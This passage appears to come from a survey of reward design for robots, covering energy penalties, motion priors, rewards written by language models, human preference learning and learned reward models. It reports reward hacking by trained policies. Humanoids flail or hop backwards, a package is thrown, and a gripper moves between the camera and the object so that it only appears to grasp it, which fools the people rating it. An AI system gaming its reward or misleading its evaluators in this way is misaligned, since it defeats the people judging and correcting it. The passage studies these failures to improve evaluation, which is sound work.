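A movement can also look right and be physically impossible. *PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows an animation that looks realistic but ends in a fall when a simulated body attempts it, and a strange-looking one that the body performs without trouble. Penalties on torque and impact therefore measure something related to naturalness, but not naturalness itself. Physical feasibility and naturalness do overlap, since a network that Zhao and colleagues trained on both feasibility and human choices matched human choices better than one trained on the choices alone.

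### A single penalty for energy

The best evidence in favour of handcrafted gait rewards comes from a very short one. Animals spend much of their energy on moving, so evolution has probably favoured gaits that save it. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether saving energy would lead a robot dog to the same gaits. Their reward at each step was

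r = 20·v\* − 20·|v − v\*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)² − 0.04·P

Here v is the robot's forward speed, v\* is the target speed and P is the power its motors use. The first term is a bonus for staying upright. A robot that stands still without using power earns 20v\* − 20v\* = 0, while one that moves straight ahead at the target speed earns 20v\* − 0.04P. Walking at that speed therefore earns more than standing still unless it takes a great deal of power, and the gait that uses the least power scores highest.

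The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds. The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9 and bounced at 1.5, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each bounce. The real robot used the same gaits. In simulation, the learned policies used about a third as much energy per metre as a conventional controller with a fixed walking pattern, and about half as much as one with a fixed trot. The reward did not include the separate penalties that other engineers write for things like torque, slipping feet and abrupt commands, but these penalties still fell during training. Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet rapidly under every policy.

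Energy may work well as a reward term here because energy use helps cause natural gaits in animals, while jerk and foot height are only some of the visible features of those gaits.

But the reward alone was not enough. The successful policies trained on slightly bumpy ground, which made the robot lift its feet without a reward for foot clearance. On flat ground, with the same reward, all ten training runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits. A single policy for all speeds also failed at first, because it trotted at high speeds where bouncing would have saved energy. Fu and colleagues had to start its training with examples from the three separate policies. So the engineers still shaped the gait, partly through the terrain and the order of training instead of extra reward terms.

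Fu and colleagues identified the gaits from the order in which the feet touched the ground and did not ask people to rate them. They also compared the robot's speeds, adjusted for leg length, with those at which animals change gait. The closest match was with sheep (1.110 against 1.10 for bouncing). The researchers chose the target speeds, so this match matters less than the fact that the robot adopted a suitable gait at each speed.

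Saving energy does not explain every natural movement. *Human-Likeness Indicator for Robot Posture Control and Balance* (2022) found that the most human-like way for a robot to balance did not always use the least energy at the ankles. People also gesture, dance and march in ways that use more energy than necessary.

### Learning style from a few seconds of dog

Escontrela and colleagues replaced the style terms with a reward learned from recordings of a German shepherd. They used adversarial motion priors, a method from computer animation in which the robot's policy and a second neural network, the discriminator, train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the robot's movements from the dog's.

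The recordings total only 4.5 seconds and show the dog pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. A dog and a robot have different proportions, so the researchers first converted the recordings into joint angles and speeds for the robot. They then split the movement into pairs of consecutive states, s and s′, such as a leg's position at one moment and the next.

The discriminator reads one pair and outputs a number, D. Its training pushes D towards 1 for pairs from the dog and towards −1 for pairs from the robot by minimising

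loss = average over dog pairs of (D − 1)² + average over robot pairs of (D + 1)² + 5 × average over dog pairs of (slope of D)²

The last term keeps D from changing sharply when a dog's movement changes slightly. Without it, a tiny change in the robot's posture could produce a large change in its reward, which can make training unstable.

The robot's style reward for each movement is

style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

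This gives 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. If the robot imitated the dog perfectly, the discriminator could only guess, and its loss would be lowest at D = 0, so the robot would earn 0.75.

The total reward adds the style reward to the ordinary reward for speed and turning:

r = 0.35 × task + 0.65 × style

Suppose the task reward has a maximum of 1. A robot that matches the speed command perfectly by vibrating its legs earns 0.35 if the discriminator recognises the vibration with certainty. A robot that moves exactly like the dog and scores 0.9 for speed earns 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.80.

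In each round of training, 5,280 simulated robots take 24 steps each. The discriminator scores their movements, and both networks then update. As the robot improves, the discriminator must detect subtler differences, so the style reward becomes harder to obtain. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor and covered about four years of simulated movement.

They compared the three rewards by cost of transport, which is motor power divided by the robot's weight times its speed. Lower is better.

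| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed and turning only | With 13 handcrafted style terms | With style learned from the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The handcrafted reward terms removed most of the wasted energy, and the dog recordings reduced energy use by a further fifth to a third. The robot trained on the recordings ran slightly slower than commanded, at 1.52 metres per second instead of 1.6. When the operator raised the commanded speed from 1 to 2 metres per second, the real robot changed gait as a dog does, from a pace, in which the legs on each side move together, to a canter.

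However, the comparison used one handcrafted reward, which penalised torque only lightly and had no direct term for energy. Fu and colleagues used the same model of robot but measured energy differently, so the two sets of results cannot show whether the dog recordings work better than a plain energy penalty. No one rated how natural the gaits looked.

### What the engineer still has to supply

Motion data replaces the description of style, but the engineer still has to write the task reward and set its weight. With the weights above, a robot that moved exactly like the dog but earned nothing for speed would get a reward of 0.49, more than the vibrating robot that obeyed every command. The engineer also has to find suitable recordings and fit them to the robot's body.

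Those recordings may themselves come from a handcrafted reward. Miao and colleagues trained a robot dog on flat ground with ordinary handcrafted style terms, recorded its gait instead of an animal's, and used that recording as the example of good style on rough ground. This saves the engineer from writing new style terms for every terrain, but any fault in the original terms can pass into the recording.

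Researchers now use motion priors widely for humanoids. In October 2026, *DAMP* reported that a humanoid trained with one had crossed every obstacle in a real competition arena. But motion priors have not eliminated handcrafted reward terms. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning with Selective Adversarial Motion*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people to help a humanoid walk, climb stairs and goose-step. Their total reward for walking is 0.2 times the style reward plus 0.8 times the task reward. The style reward cannot exceed 0.3, so it adds at most 0.06 per step. Most of the total comes from the task reward, which includes a hand-designed pattern for the hips and knees and weighted terms for speed, posture, foot height, smoothness and torque. Goose-stepping needs further terms for straight legs, lifted calves and kicking feet.

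Wu and colleagues did not use the motion prior for running and jumping because they expected recordings of ordinary human movement to limit the robot's fast, powerful movements. For jumping, they instead gave large rewards for height and take-off speed and penalized small hops when the robot should be standing. They conclude that using the prior selectively works better than using it for every movement. But their training curves compare goose-stepping with the prior to jumping without it, so any difference could come from the prior or from the movements themselves.

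Motion recordings usually describe positions and speeds, not forces, so a robot can copy a person's posture and still put its feet down too hard. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, instead trained a discriminator on balance, momentum and contact forces. Their humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than one trained with an ordinary motion prior, and recovered in about half the time. Their examples came from an optimisation program rather than recordings of people, so an engineer again had to specify what good movement is.

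### How natural humanoids look to people

Energy use and gait diagrams are indirect evidence of naturalness, which people can judge directly. In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to rate 1,000 five-second clips, half showing people and half showing humanoid robots. The researchers transferred every movement to the same plain computer-generated body to hide metal shells and exposed joints. The scale ran from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a person).

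| Action | People | Real humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 |

The robots came closest to people in slow or rhythmic actions and were furthest from them in fast ones. The clips came from 28 teams at public events, and the teams may have trained or programmed their robots differently, so the gap does not measure how well handcrafted rewards work. Some of the gap may also come from the software that extracted the movements, which was designed for human bodies. A newer humanoid, XPeng's IRON, did much better. In clips that Li and colleagues tested later, it scored 4.36 on average, higher than the people in the walking clips.

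Even the human clips averaged well below 5. When people imitated robots, their scores overlapped with those of real robots, so raters were responding to the style of the movement and could not always tell whether a person or a robot had produced it.

The researchers also tested whether software could replace the raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025 that accepts video, reached a rank correlation of at most 0.23 with the human scores, while a small network trained on the ratings reached 0.68. Li and colleagues suggest using that network as a reward, but did not train a robot on it.

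### Language models that write the reward

Another approach keeps the formula but has a language model write it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, compares methods of this kind on a shared benchmark called BIRD. Most of them repeat the same loop:

1. The language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. It does not see the reference reward, which is the handcrafted reward supplied with the task.
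2. An automatic check rejects programs that do not run.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining reward.
4. The method scores the policies. Some methods use the benchmark's own measures, while others show images of the robot to a vision-language model and ask how well it did.
5. The method keeps the best reward or rewards and gives the language model a report on the results, and the model writes revised versions.

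In one run on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight rewards that all looked reasonable enough to pass the check. The policy trained with the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained with the worst never succeeded.

The researchers compared six published methods, including Eureka and the Reward Design Agent, on up to 21 simulated tasks. Most searches trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best on every set of tasks except the humanoid ones, where the Reward Design Agent did better. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

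The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. Two of these were keeping the version of each policy that scored highest during training instead of the last version, and summarising the feedback for the language model. The researchers also added five simple changes to the Reward Design Agent, and the resulting method beat the original. A variant that ranked candidates by the reference reward came first overall. They did not try other language models, so the ranking might change with a different one.

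On the tabletop tasks, the distance between the best generated reward and the engineers' reference reward grew slightly over five rounds of revision for every method measured. Rewards closer to the reference did not produce better policies. Many different formulas seem to work for such tasks, which fits the earlier evidence that handcrafted rewards do well when success is easy to detect.

### High scores without walking

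Two authors rated 257 clips for completion and naturalness on five-point scales. No method, including the two new ones, consistently produced movement that was both successful and natural on the care and humanoid tasks.

The clearest failures involved humanoids that had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed as they moved forward. The walking reward already includes some style terms, since it multiplies scores for upright posture, speed and low motor effort, but these did not prevent flailing.

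The researchers used the reference reward to score these policies and, in some methods, to choose which generated reward to keep, but not to train the policies directly. The strange gaits could therefore have come from the language model's formulas or the learning algorithm. To test this, the researchers wrote two movements by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and another that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies, so the engineers' formula itself gives high scores to movements that nobody would call walking or crawling.

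Similarly, the scratching robot that pressed painfully hard on a patient's arm scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward representing the patient's preferences. An engineer who looked only at the main reward would have missed the danger.

Such extreme cases were a minority outside the humanoid tasks. Across all the clips, raters gave 75 a high score for completion and gave 11 of those (15%) a low score for naturalness.

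The ratings have important limits. The two raters were authors, so they knew what the study was about, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. They overlapped on only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, so the lower correlation between their naturalness ratings could be due to chance. They gave identical scores more often for naturalness (53% of clips) than for completion (42%). When the same rater saw a clip twice without warning, the two naturalness ratings had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for completion. Some of the disagreement about naturalness may therefore come from each rater's own uncertainty rather than from differences in taste.

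The researchers argue that most people would agree with their negative findings. This is easy to accept for a humanoid that hops backwards, but less certain for robot arms, where the raters themselves were often unsure. A larger group of outside raters would be needed to show how much people disagree about slightly stiff movements, and whether a robot should learn each person's preference, as one simulated robot learned a backflip from people's comparisons.

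Using a vision-language model as the judge does not yet solve the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's completion ratings for high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.42 on average, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. The model also rated some clips in which the camera view hid the part of the scene that mattered. The human raters noticed the obstructed views, and the researchers filmed the robots again from a better angle.

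## Experiments that replace the handcrafted formula

Researchers have tried having language models write the reward formula, people compare examples of behaviour, and vision models score camera images. These methods are meant to work for almost any task, whereas motion recordings for gaits and learned scores for tidy tables each serve one quality. The engineer no longer has to choose terms and weights, but a person or a program still has to decide which behaviour is better. The robot can learn to exploit mistakes in that judgement, as it does with mistakes in a formula.

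### Formulas written by a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the loop of writing, testing and revising rewards that many later methods follow. The language model GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in each of five rounds, and the researchers ran this search five times per task. They selected the best reward in each round using a fitness function, a separate measure of success that came with the task. GPT-4 then revised that reward after receiving figures on how each of the reward's terms had changed during training.

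In one of the paper's examples, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a target angle. After some revision, the reward was

r = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin

The first term rises as the object nears the target angle, and the second as a fingertip nears the object. The third looks like a penalty for spinning too fast. It is zero up to a speed of 0.5, but above that it is exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which shrinks as the speed rises. So the robot loses more reward for spinning the object slightly too fast (0.12 at a speed of 0.6) than for spinning it much too fast (about 0.001 at 1.5). The search keeps whichever reward leads to the highest fitness, without checking whether each term does what its name suggests.

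Judged by fitness, the method works well. Ma and colleagues tested it on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and report that its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, since in their detailed results Eureka did at least as well as the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one set and 15 of 20 in the other). They did not adjust the learning algorithm to suit Eureka, but used settings originally tuned for the experts' rewards. However, Eureka could choose among up to 400 candidate rewards per task by checking their fitness.

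Eureka needs a formula for success, as did the search that Singh and colleagues ran on their food-and-water grid. For the 20 two-handed tasks, that formula checked whether the robot had succeeded. Ma and colleagues also tried using written feedback from people, which again relies on human judgment.

### A model that watches the robot

Eureka's automatic feedback consists only of numbers, so the language model cannot distinguish two policies that reach the same score in different ways. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a visual review. Its system uses GPT-5, which can read images. The system first splits an instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards, each a weighted sum with a term for every subtask. After training a policy on each reward, it examines images of the robot and gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with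 an explanation. It then keeps the reward with the highest average score, rewords any subtask whose description was too vague, and revises the code to correct the faults it found. It does this for five rounds.

The researchers tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks, such as inserting a peg or plugging in a charger, and four tasks for a simulated humanoid: pushing objects, going through a door, delivering a package and making a basketball shot. They measured success with each benchmark's own check. Alignment is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the robot followed the instruction.

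| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted, from the benchmark | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the tabletop, the visual review made little difference. On the humanoid tasks it raised alignment by about half without raising success.

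In the package task, the humanoid was instructed to walk up to the package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to the target. The humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead, which counted as success. Lee and colleagues are less clear about what happened with the handcrafted reward. They write in a caption that both rewards led to kicking or throwing, but in the text that the humanoid trained on the handcrafted reward reached the package and did not deliver it.

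The Reward Design Agent's first attempts were not much better. Within two rounds its humanoid was delivering the package every time, but it did so by leaning its torso against the box, and its alignment was only 0.30. GPT-5 noticed the weak hand contact and changed the reward for moving the box forward to

forward reward × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If either hand leaves the box, this product falls to zero, however fast the box moves. In a weighted sum, a fast enough shove with the chest could have made up for the lost hand contact. By the end of the search, alignment had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the handcrafted reward. The new formula corrects only the fault GPT-5 had detected, so a humanoid could still earn reward by resting both hands on the box and pushing with its chest.

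GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, scored the alignment without human raters. It rated five videos of each policy, four times each. The Reward Design Agent had already used a similar model's judgments to choose its rewards, which gives it an advantage on this measure if the two models miss the same flaws. The researchers also wrote the humanoid instructions themselves, because the benchmark had none. The benchmark's engineers may have cared only about where the package ended up, in which case their reward's low alignment partly reflects a difference of purpose. The two people who rated videos in the October 2026 comparison did not find its humanoids consistently successful and natural.

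The higher alignment scores seem to come from the visual review. In tests on the package and charger tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka that resumed training from earlier policies raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks then raised success from 0.83 to 1 but hardly changed alignment. The subtasks could also interfere with each other. In the basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it.

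### Rewards learned from comparisons

A person who cannot write a formula for good movement can often say which of two movements is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such answers into a reward for modern neural networks. Their method runs three processes at once:

1. The robot practises in simulation, earning whatever reward a neural network currently predicts.
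2. A person watches pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The network adjusts its rewards to fit all the answers so far.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. If the network's rewards add up to S₁ over the first clip and S₂ over the second, the model predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

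P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, P is 0.73. If the person chooses the second clip instead, training lowers the rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second. After many answers, the totals reflect how often people choose one kind of behaviour over another. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, so that a lapse in attention would not distort the rewards too much. The method treats a person's choices as evidence of what they want, as inverse reward design does with a formula.

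Their best-known example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, compares it with a handcrafted reward that took two hours to write:

r = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The robot trained on this formula did flip, but the post calls the result "a lot less elegant". The robot trained on comparisons landed upright each time, which the formula has no term to reward. The researchers made the comparisons and judged the elegance themselves, so this is more an illustration than a test.

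On eight standard simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons usually worked only slightly less well than training with 700 computer-generated ones based on the true reward. A four-legged robot did better with the human comparisons. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, and this guided learning better than the benchmark's handcrafted bonus for staying upright.

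### What the judge can't see

Comparisons remove the need to describe good behaviour, but the robot learns to produce whatever looks good to the person watching. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The failure resembles that of Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot that closes its eyes, except that here the robot misled a person.

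Force is harder to judge from video than depth. The benchmark rewards penalised large motor torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because people watching a clip cannot see torque. For the same reason, a person watching a video of the care robot that pressed on a patient's arm might have approved of it. The patient would have felt the pressure, but training usually needs far more attempts than anyone would agree to undergo.

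People also need to keep comparing clips during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, the network learned just part of the goal. In the video game *Pong*, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The early clips had contained too little good play to teach the network the difference between not losing and winning. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with a learned formula as the proxy. Fresh comparisons correct the problem because people see the new behaviour and rate it lower.

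The reward in the robot tasks was still Markov, so it could not penalize a second jolt more than the first, however many comparisons people made. The researchers note that a network with memory could score a whole sequence.

### One question for each quality

Asking people only which attempt is better overall also hides the trade-offs. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt, it uses its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to say which is better overall, so their answers give the robot a confused signal.

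In Freeform Preference Learning, people instead name the qualities they care about, such as speed or hygiene, which the paper calls axes. They then choose the better attempt on each axis. A vision-language model learns from these choices to answer questions such as "What is the score for hygiene?", using the Bradley–Terry formula on one axis at a time. It scores each moment using images from the whole attempt so far, so in principle it can take a second jolt into account.

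The researchers trained their policy to imitate recorded attempts, good and bad, from a prompt that states how each one scored. This keeps the scores separate, whereas adding them together would have brought back the weighted sum. A prompt for the toast task might be "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1", where 0 is average and each unit is one standard deviation. After training, the user asks for high scores and the robot produces the kind of behaviour that went with them. This method optimises the learned scores less aggressively than ordinary reinforcement learning does, because the robot imitates attempts it has seen instead of searching freely for whatever scores highest.

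The four tasks with a real robot arm were setting a table, plating toast, folding shorts and putting a cube into a chosen bowl. The results table shows success rates over 20 attempts for each method on each task.

| Training method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
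| One overall preference, same number of video pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall preference, similar number of answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The new method's average success rate was 38 percentage points above the next best. Part of that lead comes from the cube task, in which the user tells the robot which of three bowls to use. The imitation methods couldn't take this instruction, so their success rates were close to the one in three expected from chance. Without that task, the lead over the next best method is 33 points. The experiment didn't include a handcrafted reward, so it shows that several questions work better than one, but not whether they work better than a formula.

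The table-setting task comes closest to measuring how a robot does a task. Methods that learned only from success put the items in the right places but often dropped the plates. Freeform Preference Learning placed them more carefully.

Two further comparisons in simulation used other training methods. One averaged the new method's scores across all axes and gave more weight to attempts with a high average. It put two objects into the right containers in the right order in 18% of trials, compared with 84% for the full method. Besides the averaging, the two methods also differ in how they train the policy. A method with one overall preference reached 79%, so separate axes added little on this task.

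Another simulated task tested whether the robot could combine qualities it had never seen together. The demonstrations showed it placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When asked to place the nut quickly on the right peg, the robot took 253 steps on average, while policies trained on overall preferences took more than 390.

The researchers set the axes in advance for three of the four real tasks, so the axes were less free than the method's name suggests. For toast, people wrote 41 different labels, but these covered only six topics. None of the axes concerned the comfort of people nearby, although the paper gives that as an example of what a good reward for table setting should include. The user also has to choose the target scores. A household no longer has to decide how much speed to trade for care during training, but when the robot cannot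 score high on both, someone has to decide which target to lower.

### Rewards that read camera images

Collecting comparisons for every task is slow, so several groups have trained general reward models, which take an instruction and a robot's camera images and score how well the robot is doing. A household could in principle type "set the table carefully" and need no formula or comparisons of its own.

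Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three such models with human scores for real robot attempts. They measured how often a model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as people did. For picking up and placing objects, the models' rankings matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs. The match was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and 52% to 62% for using tools, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

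The models tended to misjudge how the robot did a task. In one video, a robot had to move a lid to the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising because the robot was otherwise making progress. Tian and colleagues attribute such mistakes to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations, since laboratories rarely keep or publish their failures. They report that showing one of the models real videos of failures brought its rankings closer to people's.

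### Opening the wrong drawer

A reward model's disagreement with people matters more once a robot trains on its scores. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CRITICHACK* with a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Their starting policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of simulated attempts and made a wrong-drawer failure in 14.1%, meaning it pulled the upper drawer more than 2 centimetres further open without completing the task. Some training runs used the general reward model Robometer, some used a second model, RoboReward-8B, and others used the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. The team then tried some of the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials per row of the table.

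| Training reward | Simulated success | Simulated wrong-drawer failures | Success on real arm | Wrong-drawer failures on real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points | – | – |
| True completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with either reward model made the robot better at the task but also more likely to open the wrong drawer. On the real arm, training with Robometer nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures. Training on true completion raised success without a clear change in those failures, so the reward, not the task or the learning algorithm, caused the increase.

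An engineer would probably have trusted Robometer. The success rate rose during training, and the model seemed accurate on the starting policy. If we pick one successful attempt and one failure at random, Robometer gives the success a higher score 85% of the time. But when the failure is a wrong-drawer one, that figure drops to 54%, little better than a coin toss. The overall figure hides this because wrong-drawer attempts made up only about 17% of the failures. In most of the others the robot achieved very little, and Robometer ranked successes above those about 91% of the time:

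0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Robometer detected that a drawer was opening but not whether it was the one the instruction specified. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

### Which outcomes grow

A reward model can rank successes above wrong-drawer failures and still make both more common. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy changes the share of each possible attempt according to

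new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

Every high-scoring attempt becomes more common at the expense of low-scoring ones. The calculation below uses the researchers' average scores and β = 0.5, and assumes that all attempts with the same outcome have the same score. The score for other failures follows from the overall average of 0.32.

| Outcome | Starting share | Robometer's average score | New share |
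|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score slightly below successes, because the outcomes they replace score much lower. In general, light training makes an outcome more common if its average score is higher than the average of the outcomes it competes with. Under stronger training, the highest scores matter most. In some of the researchers' other experiments, wrong-drawer attempts received the highest scores, and training eventually lowered the success rate.

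Which outcomes compete depends on the task. Luo and colleagues also trained a robot to stack a red cube on a block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed mainly with stacking the right one. In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and right ones 0.55, and the researchers predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase. Wrong stacks rose from 20% of attempts to 69%. In two other arrangements, right stacks scored higher, and wrong stacks disappeared after training.

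This gives engineers a test to run before training. The robot makes a few hundred attempts with its starting policy, someone labels the outcomes, and the engineer compares the outcomes' average scores. The test's prediction was correct in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. The test needed at most 512 attempts, while a single training run took 5,040.

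The test would also work for other rewards and faults. For example, an engineer could check whether attempts that hide clutter score higher than the average attempt at tidying. But the engineer has to think of the fault first, and the starting policy has to produce it often enough to measure. If the robot never leans over a guest before training, the engineer has no scores for that behavior.

### Putting the other objects back

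Luo and colleagues then tried to remove the credit that Robometer gave for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final scene and returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position. They re-rendered the images from this corrected scene and scored them with Robometer. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now looked as if nothing had happened, and the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

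With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. Both changes were about the same as with the true completion reward. On the real arm, the policies opened the right drawer in 18.3% of trials and the wrong one in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help.

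The repair changes what the robot is rewarded for but does not penalise it for disturbing other objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed because even good attempts nudged the neighbouring drawers. A household might object to only some of those nudges, and the repair does not distinguish between them.

It also depends on a simulator and on an instruction that names its objects, as "open the middle drawer" does. "Tidy the living room" doesn't name them, because working out which objects should move is part of the task. Comfort is even harder to handle, because although a simulator can put a drawer back where it was, a guest who leaned away from the robot may have been reacting to the movement the reward should penalise. To apply the repair to these qualities, someone would have to specify which changes count, which is much of the work the reward model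 was supposed to save.

### How far to trust a learned reward

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., November 2026) surveys 114 methods and sorts them into five families by what they assess: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which attempt is better, how well the current stage is going, or several of these at once. Freeform Preference Learning is in the family that compares attempts, and Robometer is in the family that combines several assessments. Eureka falls outside the families because its language model writes a formula for each task instead of judging the robot.

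They also tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best were good at comparing finished attempts, and picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would have been right less than half the time. But they were much worse at following a task from moment to moment. GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent general-purpose model, had the best overall score for detecting setbacks when it saw the whole video in order, yet it noticed only about a quarter of them. The general-purpose models often recognised a setback when a robot dropped something, but rarely when it put something in the wrong place, because a wrong placement looks like progress unless you check the instruction.

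A common accuracy test checks whether a model's scores rise from start to finish in videos of successful attempts. Liang and colleagues point out that a clock would get a perfect result, since its reading always rises. Several models that did well on this test still gave high scores after the robot had undone its own work.

The accuracy a reward model needs therefore depends on its use. To choose the best of several finished attempts, the model only has to rank them correctly, and the robot has little opportunity to exploit the model's mistakes. Training a policy on the scores requires far more accuracy, because training pushes the policy toward behaviour that the model overrates. Liang and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested is ready for policy training, and they cite the wrong-drawer experiment as an example of the risk.

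None of the 27 models could flag that the images didn't show what mattered for the task. When the camera view hid the task completely, most of the models that compared two images at a time still indicated progress. The gripper that only appeared to grasp its object fooled people in 2017 for a similar reason, and they solved the problem by changing what the camera showed. A robot that trains without people watching would need a reward model that can request a better view.
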